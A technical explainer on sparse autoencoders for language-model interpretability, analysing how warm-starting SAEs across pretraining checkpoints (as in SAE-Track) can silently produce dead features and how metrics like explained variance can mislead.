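# Warm-starting sparse autoencoders across training checkpoints: how weight transfer can fail through dead features

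## Sparse autoencoders, dead features and explained variance

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks the internal activity of a larger network into simpler parts. Inside a language model, each layer turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into an activation vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. Individual numbers seldom have a clear meaning. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model uses overlapping directions to represent more concepts than the vector has dimensions. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. Each unit of the dictionary is called a feature (or "latent" in many papers) and ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as legal boilerplate or the opening of a sentence.

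Researchers can't tell from a finished model when a feature arose, how it changed, or which features vanished during training. To find out, they need SAEs for many checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs at seven checkpoints of two small open models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. The rate at which new features appeared fell about fortyfold over the first 1% of training. In the larger model, deleting 49 long-lived features together raised the prediction loss by 0.52 nats, compared with 0.14 nats for a matched set that sat in similar positions at the end of training but had not held them for as long. An SAE for the last checkpoint alone could not have separated the two groups.

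Training a separate SAE for every checkpoint takes a lot of compute. According to the April instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the compute for one SAE grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on 8 billion tokens each. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used 40 billion tokens to train a single SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4. This training must be repeated for every checkpoint and every layer. Stecher and colleagues needed 56 SAEs to cover just four layers per model, and they trained each one on only about 256,000 activation vectors.

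Two SAEs that start from different random weights order their features arbitrarily, so a feature at step 0 has no relation to the feature with the same index at step 600, as *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out. Starting each SAE from the weights of the previous one lets each feature keep its index and also shortens training. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the later SAEs in such a chain need less than a twentieth of the training steps. However, inherited features can stop activating when the model's activations have changed.

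### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ entries, and let the SAE have $n$ features, with $n$ much larger than $d$. The encoder computes a pre-activation $z_i$ for each feature and passes it through an activation rule $\sigma$. The decoder adds up the results:

$$z = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad f = \sigma(z), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

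Feature $i$ has one row of the encoder, $w_i$, and one column of the decoder, $d_i$. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the activation $f_i$ as measuring how much of the feature is present and $d_i$ as specifying what it represents. The decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ is the vector that the SAE outputs when no feature fires, and in a well-trained SAE it lies near the centre of the data. Some versions, including Anthropic's, do not subtract $b_{\text{dec}}$ before encoding, which changes little in principle because $b_{\text{enc}}$ can absorb the difference.

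Training minimises the reconstruction error plus, in most designs, a penalty $S$ on activity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

ReLU, the oldest of the three common activation rules, sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Researchers usually pair it with the L1 penalty, $S(f) = \sum_i f_i$. Because this penalty increases with the size of each activation, it biases reconstructions towards zero. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a single feature and $\lambda = 1$, where the correct value is 1 but the loss is lowest at 1/2. Halving every activation and doubling every decoder column also halves the penalty without changing the output, so researchers usually hold the decoder columns to length 1. Anthropic's method instead multiplies each activation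 in the penalty by the length of its decoder column.

A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations for each token and zeroes the rest. Because $k$ sets the sparsity directly, the main loss is just the reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty.

JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. The feature outputs $z_i$ if $z_i$ exceeds $\theta_i$, and zero otherwise. The penalty counts active features instead of summing their sizes. $\theta_i$ enters the loss only through a step function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues train the threshold with a substitute gradient that is non-zero only when $z_i$ is within a narrow band around $\theta_i$. On Gemma 2 9B, their JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations as well as TopK SAEs of equal sparsity, and often slightly better.

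### Why a silent feature stays silent

Write $r = x - \hat{x}$ for the part of the activation that the SAE missed. For one input, the reconstruction error gives feature $i$ these gradients:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = -2 f_i\, r, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = -2\,(d_i \cdot r)\,\sigma'(z_i)\,(x - b_{\text{dec}})$$

When the feature is off, $f_i = 0$, so the first gradient is zero. The slope $\sigma'(z_i)$ is also zero, so the second gradient and the gradient on the feature's encoder bias are zero too. The L1 penalty does not help, because its gradient contains the same factor $\sigma'(z_i)$. This holds for any $r$, so the feature receives no update even if the reconstruction is very poor and $d_i$ points exactly along the missing part.

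In a sparse code, each feature should be inactive on most inputs. A feature that is inactive on all of them is a problem, and is called dead. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, distinguish two ways a feature can die. Under any rule with a ReLU or a threshold, a feature dies if no input raises its pre-activation high enough to activate it. In a TopK SAE, a feature with positive pre-activations also dies if, on every input, at least $k$ other features have higher pre-activations.

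A dead feature can still recover without a gradient of its own, because the rest of the SAE keeps learning. The shared bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ may move and lift $z_i$ above zero, or competing features may shrink. Simon and colleagues observed both, but recovery was slow. Where the activations had a large constant offset, between 75% and 90% of features were still dead after 2 million steps. Several repair methods add a loss term to supply the missing gradient.

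### Counting dead features

A feature is dead if it never fires within a stated window of tokens. Studies use different windows, and some instead count a feature as dead if it fires below a minimum rate, so death rates from different studies may not be comparable.

Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. Stecher and colleagues count a feature as alive if its activation exceeds $10^{-6}$ on at least 100 of 20,000 sampled tokens (0.5%). A feature that fires once in every thousand tokens is alive by the first definition, because it fires about 10,000 times in 10 million tokens, but it fails the second test because it fires only about 20 times in the sample.

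The SAEs of Stecher and colleagues let 32 features fire per token, so the firing rates of all features in one dictionary add up to 32, and at most 32 / 0.005 = 6,400 features can fire on 0.5% or more of tokens. Each dictionary for Pythia-160M has about 49,000 features, so at least 87% must fall below that threshold, however well the SAE is trained. The study's figure of 2,408 active features at the last checkpoint therefore counts frequently used features, and the rest are not necessarily dead.

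Even if a feature counts as dead only when it never fires, the result depends on how much data is checked. In the January 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's team counted a feature as dead if it hadn't fired in 2 million tokens. By April, the team was using a window of 10 million samples. A feature that fires at random, on average once in 5 million tokens, has a 67% chance of being counted as dead over 2 million tokens and a 14% chance over 10 million. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a firing rate below 0.01% as an example threshold and advise adapting it to the case. That threshold would discard a feature that fired 500 times in 10 million tokens.

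A minimum firing rate is useful because very wide SAEs can fill up with features that fire extremely rarely and have no evident meaning. Anthropic's February 2024 *Circuits Updates* describes a cluster of such features taking up most of a dictionary's capacity. A rule that counts features as dead only if they never fire would count all of these as alive, given a long enough window.

The share of dead features varies widely under any of these rules. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died when they took no precautions, which made reconstruction much worse. With precautions, only 7% died in their largest SAE. The share depends as much on the activations as on the training method. With identical settings, Simon and colleagues got almost no dead features on the language model GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

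### Measuring quality: L0, loss recovered and explained variance

L0 is the average number of features active per token. Reconstruction gets easier as more features fire, so comparisons between SAEs are fair only at similar L0. In Anthropic's tests on a four-layer model, raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 cut L0 from 82 to 9 and more than doubled the normalised reconstruction error. L0 does not show how many features are dead, because a TopK SAE has an L0 of $k$ whether fifty thousand different features fire across the dataset or only five hundred do. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) therefore separately tracks L0, the share of inputs on which no feature fires, and the share of features that have not fired in the last ten million token occurrences.

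Cross-entropy loss recovered measures whether the reconstruction is good enough for the model to work with. Researchers replace the layer's activations with the SAE's output, let the model carry on, and record its prediction loss. They compare that with the loss of the untouched model and with the loss after setting the activations to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{CE_{\text{SAE}} - CE_{\text{model}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{model}}}$$

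If the model's own loss is 3 nats and zeroing the layer raises it to 11, zeroing adds 8 nats. An SAE whose output gives a loss of 3.4 recovers 7.6 of those, or 95%. Gao and colleagues object that zeroing the main activation stream is so destructive that even poor SAEs score well. Their largest SAE recovered 98.2%, yet GPT-4 running on its output predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The measure is also unreliable at early checkpoints, because a barely trained model predicts badly with or without the layer, and the ratio then divides by a small difference in loss.

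Explained variance compares the SAE's error with the error of always guessing the mean activation $\mu$:

$$EV = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mu \rVert^2}$$

Many papers report the fraction itself, as "normalised MSE" or "fraction of variance unexplained". Both averages have to come from the checkpoint under test.

To illustrate the range, suppose a toy layer has two dimensions and $x$ is $(2, 0)$ half the time and $(-2, 0)$ the other half. The mean is zero and the variance is 4.

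| Reconstruction of $(2, 0)$ | Squared error | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| $(1.8, 0.4)$: nearly right | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2 | 0.95 |
| $(0, 0)$: nothing fires, output is the mean | 4 | 0 |
| $(0, 2)$: right length, orthogonal direction | 4 + 4 = 8 | −1 |

(The reconstructions of $(-2, 0)$ are the mirror images.) A dictionary that fires at full strength in the wrong directions can thus score lower than a silent one. If the reconstruction has the right length but lies at an angle $\varphi$ to the target, explained variance is $2\cos\varphi - 1$, which is 0.73 at 30 degrees and 0 at 60. A low score on a transferred SAE therefore does not prove that its features have died, which can only be determined by counting dead features.

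### Warm starts, cold starts and activation drift

There are three ways to get an SAE for a new checkpoint. A warm start takes the weights of an SAE trained on another checkpoint and trains them further on the new activations, as Xu and colleagues do. A cold start begins from random weights. Stecher and colleagues did this, then paired features whose firing patterns correlated at 0.5 or more. Frozen transfer applies an existing SAE with no further training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applied an SAE from the final checkpoint of Pythia-160M to earlier checkpoints, and reconstruction failed on the early ones. The same study's 32 cold-started SAEs reconstructed their own checkpoints, though at a much higher L0.

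How well old weights serve depends on activation drift, the change in a layer's activations on the same text between two checkpoints. Xu and colleagues prove that, under idealised smoothness conditions, a small enough learning rate keeps the change in any one training step below a chosen limit. Saved checkpoints lie much further apart. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000 of a Pythia run there are 9,000 updates, and their small changes can add up. To a first approximation the result is

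$$x' \approx \mu' + s\,R\,(x - \mu)$$

where $R$ is a rotation, $s$ a change of scale, and $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the old and new means. Real drift also includes changes that no such formula captures, for instance when the layer begins to encode something new.

- **Rotation.** Subtract each checkpoint's mean, then average the cosine between the old and new vectors for the same tokens. A value of 1 means no rotation. Stecher and colleagues apply the cosine to decoder columns instead, and find that the directions of long-lived features at step 1,000 bear almost no resemblance to their final ones, although the firing patterns are already similar.
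- **Rescaling.** Divide the typical length of the centred vectors at the new checkpoint by the typical length at the old one. Anthropic's recipe multiplies each dataset by a constant that fixes the average length of its vectors. Recomputing that constant at every checkpoint removes most of this part of the drift.
- **Mean shift.** Divide the distance between the two means, $\lVert \mu' - \mu \rVert$, by $\lVert \sigma \rVert$, the length of the vector of per-dimension standard deviations. This adapts a ratio from Simon and colleagues, $\gamma = \lVert \mu \rVert / \lVert \sigma \rVert$, which measures how far the activations of a single model sit from zero. It is below 1 for GPT-2 and about 15 for AlphaFold3.

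When the mean activation shifts from $\mu$ to $\mu'$ between checkpoints, explained variance falls even if no feature fires. The inherited decoder bias still equals the old mean, so an SAE with no active features outputs $\mu$, but the best constant prediction is now $\mu'$. Its explained variance is $-(\lVert \mu' - \mu \rVert / \lVert \sigma \rVert)^2$, the negative square of the mean-shift ratio. This is −0.25 when the shift is half of $\lVert \sigma \rVert$ and −1 when it equals $\lVert \sigma \rVert$.

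## SAE-Track: carrying weights through a whole pretraining run

SAE-Track, which Xu and colleagues first posted in December 2024, is the fullest published example of warm-starting SAEs through pretraining. They wanted to follow individual features from a model's random initial weights to its final ones. They point out that separate SAEs for each checkpoint would take a lot of compute to train, that their features would be hard to match, and that two SAEs can learn different features even from the same activations. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, instead track features with crosscoders, which learn one shared dictionary for several checkpoints.

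### The procedure

At one chosen layer, Xu and colleagues work through the checkpoints in order:

1. Give the first SAE (SAE 0) random weights and train it at length on activations from checkpoint 0, the model before any training.
2. Copy all of its weights, including the biases, into a new SAE.
3. Train the copy briefly on activations from the next checkpoint, and save the result as the SAE for that checkpoint.
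4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the end of the run.

Each SAE depends only on the previous one and the current checkpoint, so a team could build the chain while the language model is still training. Xu and colleagues suggest that this could help developers catch unwanted features early.

The SAEs use ReLU and the L1 penalty, with decoder columns of length 1. Their input is the residual stream, the activation vector that each layer receives and adds to, which has 1,024 dimensions in Pythia-410M. Xu and colleagues plot features for that model with indices as high as 65,338, so the dictionary must have roughly 64 or more features per dimension.

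Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built the Pythia models for research on training. They saved each model at step 0, at every power of two from step 1 to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps (about 2.1 billion tokens) until step 143,000. The first version of the SAE-Track paper covers three Pythia models. A later version adds two Stanford replications of GPT-2, which have checkpoints every 10 steps at the start of training and every 1,000 steps at the end.

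| Model | Layer whose input the SAE reads | Saved checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 4 | 154 |
| Pythia-410M | 4 for the main results; also 8, 12, 16 and 20 | 154 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3 | 154 |
| Stanford GPT-2 small | 5 | 609 |
| Stanford GPT-2 medium | 6 | 609 |

The chain starts with an untrained transformer, but an SAE can still find structure in its activations. Xu and colleagues explain that these activations depend mainly on the current token and its nearby context, so repeated uses of a word form a tight cluster. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs for random and trained transformers get broadly similar quality scores, and that their features do about equally well on an automated test of interpretability. SAE 0 can therefore be a good SAE, but good scores at a later checkpoint do not show that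 the SAE has captured anything the model learned.

### Schedule and cost

Xu and colleagues number Pythia's checkpoints from 0 to 153. For Pythia-410M, they train an SAE for every checkpoint from 0 to 32 and for every fifth one from 33 onwards, reasoning that features change more slowly late in training. The schedule is even more uneven when measured in training steps. Checkpoint 10 is step 512 and checkpoint 32 is step 22,000, so the first 11 SAEs cover 0.4% of the run and the first 33 cover 15%. Over the remaining 85%, neighbouring SAEs are 5,000 steps apart.

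SAE 0 gets 300 million tokens, and the later SAEs get far fewer:

| Checkpoints | SAEs | Tokens for each | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 million | 300 million |
| 1 to 4 | 4 | 5 million | 20 million |
| 5 to 32, then every fifth from 33 to 148 | 52 | 15 million | 780 million |
| All | 57 | | 1.1 billion |

Cold-starting all 57 SAEs with 300 million tokens each would take 17.1 billion tokens, about 15.5 times as many as warm-starting them. Covering all 154 checkpoints at the same rates would take about 2.6 billion tokens with warm starts and 46.2 billion without, 18 times as many.

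The printed schedule ends at checkpoint 148, but the figures show an SAE for checkpoint 153. The paper's first version has a sparser schedule of 28 checkpoints that ends at 133, although its text also mentions 153. Both schedules use Python's `range` function, which excludes its end value. Changing that value from 153 to 154 would add the missing checkpoint to either schedule, so the omission is probably a notation error. Including checkpoint 153 raises the total by 15 million tokens.

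The 15.5-fold saving depends heavily on how many tokens each cold start is assumed to need. Xu and colleagues used 300 million for SAE 0 but do not show that it needed that many. Stecher and colleagues used roughly 256,000 activation vectors per SAE. At that rate, 57 cold starts would need under 15 million vectors, about as many as one late step of the SAE-Track chain. This does not show that cold starts need less data in general, because the two studies used different SAEs and did not compare their quality.

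Warm-starting also saves no training for someone who needs only the last SAE. By the end of the chain, the weights have been trained on 1.1 billion tokens, nearly four times as many as a single cold start uses.

### The continuity theorem

SAE-Track works only if activations change little from one checkpoint to the next. Xu and colleagues support this assumption with a theorem. Take one token in a fixed text. Let $x_t$ be its activation after $t$ training steps, and let $\Theta_t$ be the model's weights below the chosen layer. The theorem has two conditions:

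- The gradient of the model's training loss never has a length greater than $G$.
- Moving the weights by a distance $\delta$ moves the activation by at most $L\delta$. This is called a Lipschitz condition, and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant.

One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by at most $\eta G$, so

$$\lVert x_t - x_{t-1} \rVert \;\le\; L\,\lVert \Theta_t - \Theta_{t-1} \rVert \;\le\; \eta L G$$

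If $\eta < \varepsilon/(LG)$, the activation moves by less than $\varepsilon$ in that step.

In a Pythia run, only the first two links of the chain (from step 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2) span a single step. For a gap of $n$ steps, adding up the individual bounds gives

$$\lVert x_{t+n} - x_t \rVert \;\le\; n\,\eta L G$$

From step 1,000 onwards, neighbouring Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the bound is 1,000 times larger, or 5,000 times larger where the schedule uses only every fifth checkpoint. Guaranteeing the same $\varepsilon$ across that larger gap would require a learning rate 5,000 times smaller.

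This is a worst case, in which every step pushes the activation in the same direction. If the steps pointed in random directions, the distance would grow roughly with $\sqrt{n}$, so 5,000 steps would move the activation only about 71 times as far as one step. Real training lies between these extremes, and the theorem does not determine where.

The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, but Biderman and colleagues trained Pythia with Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's usual gradient size. A weight can therefore move by about $\eta$ per step even when its gradient is tiny, so a limit on the gradient no longer limits the step. For Pythia-410M, $\eta$ is 0.0003. Over the 1,000 steps between neighbouring checkpoints, a weight that keeps moving in the same direction would travel 0.3, about ten times the common starting size of around 0.03 ($1/\sqrt{1024}$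 for a layer of width 1,024). A weight that moves up and down at random would end up about 0.01 from where it started, a third of that starting size.

Xu and colleagues give no values for $L$, $G$ or $\varepsilon$, so the theorem can't be used to predict numbers for any of their models. They offer it as an intuition and concede that real training may not use a small enough learning rate. They also say that widely spaced checkpoints are one reason early features are hard to follow. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether warm-starting works across these gaps.

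### What the chain of SAEs shows

Xu and colleagues follow each feature by its index and look at the texts that activate it most strongly at each checkpoint. They distinguish token-level features, which respond mainly to one token such as "century", from concept-level features, which respond to a group of related tokens. One concept-level feature, for user authentication, activates on both "authentication" and "getRole()". Token-level features are present from checkpoint 0, while concept-level features start as noise and only later become recognisable, many of them by checkpoints 15 to 21 (steps 5,000 to 11,000).

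In a random sample of 256 features from Pythia-410M, the team found three patterns:

- **Maintaining:** the feature keeps responding to the same token.
- **Shifting:** a token-level feature moves to another token or broadens into a concept.
- **Grouping:** a noisy feature settles on a token or a concept.

Even a maintained feature can change meaning. Feature 20242 fires on "firm" throughout, but at checkpoint 0 its examples include both "hold firm" and "landscape design firm". By the end, its top examples show only the business sense. Shifting features keep the same index but change meaning altogether. Researchers can therefore use the index to line up two SAEs, but they still have to check that the feature means the same thing in both.

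To measure how features form, Xu and colleagues take the 25 tokens, each in its context, that activate feature $i$ most strongly at the final checkpoint. At each earlier checkpoint $t$, they compute the average cosine similarity between the activations of those 25 tokens, $S_i(t)$. They then subtract the same average for randomly chosen tokens:

$$M_i(t) = S_i(t) - S_{\text{random}}(t)$$

This progress measure is high from the start for token-level features. For concept-level features it starts low, rises gradually and then levels off.

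The version above provides little evidence about whether warm-starting works, because it uses only the final SAE, and only to choose the 25 tokens. Everything else comes from the language model's activations, so the curves would look the same even if every intermediate SAE were poor, as long as the final SAE selected the same tokens. A second version compares the SAEs' feature activations instead, so it depends on the whole chain. It shows the same broad pattern, often with a clearer plateau.

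Xu and colleagues also use the chain to compare each decoder column with its final direction. Similarity is low or stable at first, then rises rapidly, then plateaus. Many columns keep changing direction after the feature's meaning has settled. Some of this change may come from retraining the SAE rather than from the model. But Stecher and colleagues also found large changes in direction with cold-started SAEs, so warm-starting is unlikely to be the only cause.

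### Comparison with a conventionally trained SAE

To check quality, Xu and colleagues trained a separate SAE from random weights on the final checkpoint of Pythia-410M. They plot its total loss, reconstruction error, explained variance and L0 next to those of the warm-started SAE. They conclude that the two behave similarly and that the warm-started one converges much faster. They report these results only as curves, without final values in the text, so the size of any remaining difference is hard to judge.

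The final checkpoint is also a favourable place for this test. By the team's account, features change slowly there, and the SAE has already had dozens of rounds of training. The first few thousand steps are harder, because the model changes fastest then and the inherited SAE gets only 5 or 15 million tokens to adapt. Xu and colleagues report no cold-started SAE for those checkpoints except SAE 0, where the chain begins.

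Similar curves would not rule out a large number of dead features either, and L0 would not reveal them. An SAE with tens of thousands of features can lose many of them and still reconstruct activations well if the rest compensate.

### Running the chain backwards

The order of training in a forward chain might also bias the results. SAE 0 fills its dictionary with features of an untrained network, and these could use up capacity that later, more complex features need. Features might then appear to stabilise only because the dictionary has no room left for new ones.

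Xu and colleagues tested this by reversing the chain, starting with the SAE for the final checkpoint and fine-tuning it on progressively earlier ones. The progress measure and the decoder similarities followed much the same course as before. They conclude that the convergence reflects how the model's features develop and is not solely a by-product of training the SAEs in forward order.

The decoder result is evidence against the capacity explanation, because the reverse chain starts with a dictionary that already fits the finished model. The activation-space version of the progress measure is weaker evidence. Both chains use the same language-model activations, so the curves should agree as long as the two final SAEs pick out similar groups of tokens.

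Reversing the order cannot expose a problem that both directions share. In either chain, each SAE starts from a neighbour's weights, so nearby SAEs will tend to resemble each other, and a feature that died partway through could stay dead for the rest of the chain. Cold-started SAEs at several middle checkpoints would have been a stronger control because they inherit no weights.

### Dead features are missing from the results

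Before their analysis, Xu and colleagues remove dead features, which do not activate on any datapoint, and features with extremely low activation rates or values, which they consider meaningless. They do not report how many features fall into either group, how many tokens they checked, or what cut-off they used for the second group. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published results whether only a handful of features were dead or most of the dictionary was.

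The definition of a dead feature also differs between versions of the paper. In the first version, a feature is dead only if it never activates on any datapoint at any checkpoint. A feature that fires at checkpoint 0 but stops permanently at checkpoint 6 would therefore count as alive, even though this is the kind of loss that matters for warm-starting. The later version drops the reference to checkpoints but still doesn't report the number of dead features at any checkpoint.

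Filtering also affects the three patterns. Xu and colleagues say that maintaining, shifting and grouping cover every path they observed from an early feature to a mature one, but none of the three includes a feature that works for a while and then dies. The proportions in the sample therefore apply only to features that remained after filtering, and we can't use them to calculate what share of the original dictionary survived.

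Some features may die, because the published training loss has no term to revive silent ones and the short training at each checkpoint leaves little time for them to recover indirectly. Training uses 5 million tokens at each of checkpoints 1 to 4, half the 10-million-token window that Gao and colleagues use to decide whether a feature is dead. A feature that fires once in 5 million tokens would get about one chance to update at each of those checkpoints, and about three at each later one.

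Logging three simple counts at each checkpoint would have settled the matter: how many features fired over a fixed set of tokens before retraining, how many fired afterwards, and how many of the silent features had been active at the previous checkpoint.

### When all activations point the same way

Xu and colleagues report one failure, which they call feature collapse. At early checkpoints of one Stanford GPT-2 small model, the activations of unrelated tokens became almost parallel, with cosine similarities close to 1. They saw severe collapse in only one of the models they tested.

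The collapse first showed up as a sudden dip in the progress measure. Since $S_i(t)$ cannot exceed 1, the measure cannot exceed $1 - S_{\text{random}}(t)$. If random tokens have an average similarity of 0.98, even a perfectly formed feature scores at most 0.02. The dip is partly an artifact of the measure, but Xu and colleagues also found that tracking became unstable near the collapse, with abrupt shifts in the features.

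Feature collapse and dead-feature collapse can each occur without the other. Feature collapse happens in the language model, and researchers can detect it from the model's activations without training an SAE. Dead-feature collapse happens in the SAE, when a large part of the inherited dictionary stops firing.

They may still be connected. Activations become nearly parallel when they share a large mean and differ only slightly around it. With $\gamma$ as the length of the mean divided by the typical spread, the average cosine similarity between two random tokens is roughly

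$$\frac{\gamma^2}{1 + \gamma^2}$$

A similarity of 0.9 corresponds to a $\gamma$ of 3, and 0.98 to a $\gamma$ of 7. Simon and colleagues found far more dead features in AlphaFold3, where $\gamma$ is large, than in GPT-2, where it is small. A collapse early in training may therefore create the conditions in which features die. This is an inference, because Xu and colleagues do not report dead features before, during or after the collapse.

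A collapse also makes explained variance much more sensitive to small errors. Suppose the SAE's squared error is 1% of the average squared length of the activations. If random tokens have a similarity of 0.5, about half of the squared length is variance, and explained variance is 0.98. If the similarity is 0.98, only 2% is variance, and the same error gives an explained variance of 0.5. Explained variance can therefore drop sharply at such a checkpoint even when the SAE's error relative to the size of the activations has not changed.

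Xu and colleagues call feature collapse specific to particular models and suggest that optimisation settings may be responsible. Other work points to a more general cause. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers on simple algorithmic tasks. In a one-layer model that had to add neighbouring numbers, the average similarity between hidden states at different output positions rose to about 0.95 early in training, then fell as the model learned the task. The rise appeared in the hidden states after the attention layer, which combines information from different tokens. When they multiplied the useful attention scores by 10 from the start of training, similarity peaked at only about 0.6. They conclude that slow learning of attention patterns helps cause the collapse.

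Gopalani and Hu found the same effect in Pythia models, including the 1.4B model that Xu and colleagues also studied. In the last layer, similarity rose from 0.4–0.65 at initialisation to above 0.9 within a few training steps. Xu and colleagues saw no severe collapse in Pythia, but they looked at earlier layers. The small transformers collapsed to different degrees at different depths, so the choice of layer could explain the disagreement.

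Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) provide further support in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. They studied Pythia and OLMo, another family of open models, and found that activations rapidly concentrate in a few directions while the learning rate is still rising. The number of directions in use then grows two- to threefold before later shrinking. This sequence appeared across model sizes and layers. They measured variation around the mean, so their results don't capture the shared mean that can make activations parallel. The results do show that the shape of the activations changes greatly early in training, where SAE-Track's checkpoints are most closely spaced.

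For models with a severe collapse, Xu and colleagues recommend analysing only the checkpoints after it, where they find tracking stable. But the SAEs for those checkpoints inherit their weights from SAEs trained during the collapse, so excluding the early checkpoints from the analysis does not undo any damage already passed on. Cold-starting a new chain after the collapse would avoid inheriting it.

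## How an inherited feature falls silent when activations move

Xu and colleagues do not report how many features die along their chain of warm starts. We can still work out how a feature would die, because an encoder consists only of a dot product, a bias and an activation rule.

### One feature, rotated and shifted

Suppose a feature of a ReLU SAE has an encoder row $w$ of length 1 and an encoder bias of −1. On a typical token that expresses the feature's concept, the activation lies 3 units from the mean in the direction of $w$. The pre-activation is 3 − 1 = 2, so the feature fires with strength 2.

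The model then trains further, and researchers copy the SAE to the next checkpoint. By then the concept's direction has turned away from $w$ by an angle $\varphi$, the activations have changed in scale by a factor $s$, and their mean has moved from $\mu$ to $\mu'$. The copied decoder bias still equals the old mean. The pre-activation becomes

$$z' = 3\,s\cos\varphi + w \cdot (\mu' - \mu) - 1$$

With no change of scale ($s = 1$), four cases look like this:

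| Drift | Pre-activation | Feature's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 − 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Rotation by 60 degrees | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 (weak) |
| Rotation by 75 degrees | 0.78 − 1 ≈ −0.2 | 0 (silent) |
| Rotation by 60 degrees and a mean shift of −0.6 along $w$ | 1.5 − 0.6 − 1 = −0.1 | 0 (silent) |

Rotation alone stops this feature from firing beyond about 70.5 degrees, where $3\cos\varphi$ falls to 1. The mean shift alone would leave the feature firing at 1.4, but would lower the critical angle to about 58 degrees. A feature can therefore keep firing after either change alone and still stop firing after both.

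Further training can repair the feature at 60 degrees, where its pre-activation is 0.5, but not at 75 degrees, where it is −0.2. Suppose the decoder column equals the encoder row, the mean has not moved, and no other feature fires. At 60 degrees, the reconstruction falls short by 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 unit along the decoder column. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 adds $0.02\,(x - \mu)$ to the encoder row. This turns the row towards the concept's new direction and raises the pre-activation by 0.02 × 9 = 0.18. At 75 degrees, the reconstruction falls short by nearly as much, 0.78 units, but the slope of ReLU is zero, so the step doesn't change the feature. Retraining therefore adapts only the features whose concepts moved least.

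Real concepts vary in strength from token to token. After a rotation by $\varphi$, this feature fires on any token that lies more than $1/\cos\varphi$ units from the mean in the concept's direction. This threshold is 2 units at 60 degrees, 3.9 at 75 and 11.5 at 85. If the strongest examples reach 5 units, the feature still fires after a 75-degree rotation, but only on those examples, so it gets few updates. A count of dead features may still include it. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on synthetic data, found such features in ordinary training. At low L0, the features it counted as dead did fire, but much too rarely to register in its counting window.

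A very large rotation leaves the feature with almost no signal to detect. In a layer with 1,024 dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated directions is typically about 0.03, so the feature's pre-activation would be around −0.9. Only a token whose activation is more than 30 units from the mean could make the feature fire.

### Stale thresholds and TopK contests

A JumpReLU feature can fall silent when activations merely shrink. Suppose the same encoder row has no bias and a learned threshold of 1, and its pre-activation at the old checkpoint is 3, so the feature outputs 3. If activations shrink to 40% of their former size, the pre-activation is 1.2 and the feature outputs 1.2. If they shrink to 30%, the pre-activation is 0.9 and the output is zero. The ReLU feature also falls silent at one third of the original scale, but its output decreases gradually to zero. The JumpReLU feature never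 outputs a value between 0 and 1, so its average output gives less warning.

The threshold is also slow to adjust, because only pre-activations inside a narrow band around its current value update it. Simon and colleagues set the bandwidth to 0.001, so with a threshold of 1, a pre-activation of 0.9 is far outside the band. But every token whose pre-activation exceeds the threshold updates the encoder row, so a few strong examples can still correct it. If every token stays well below 1, neither the row nor the threshold changes.

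*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives some evidence that stale thresholds matter in practice. Its SAEs have learned thresholds, and on one layer of the language model SmolLM3-3B, reconstruction collapsed in some of them during training. Training replaced the weights of dead features from time to time. Every run that also reset those features' thresholds stayed stable, while every run that kept the old thresholds became partly or fully unstable. The language model was fixed, so the result concerns old thresholds combined with new weights, whereas a warm start with JumpReLU combines old thresholds with new activations.

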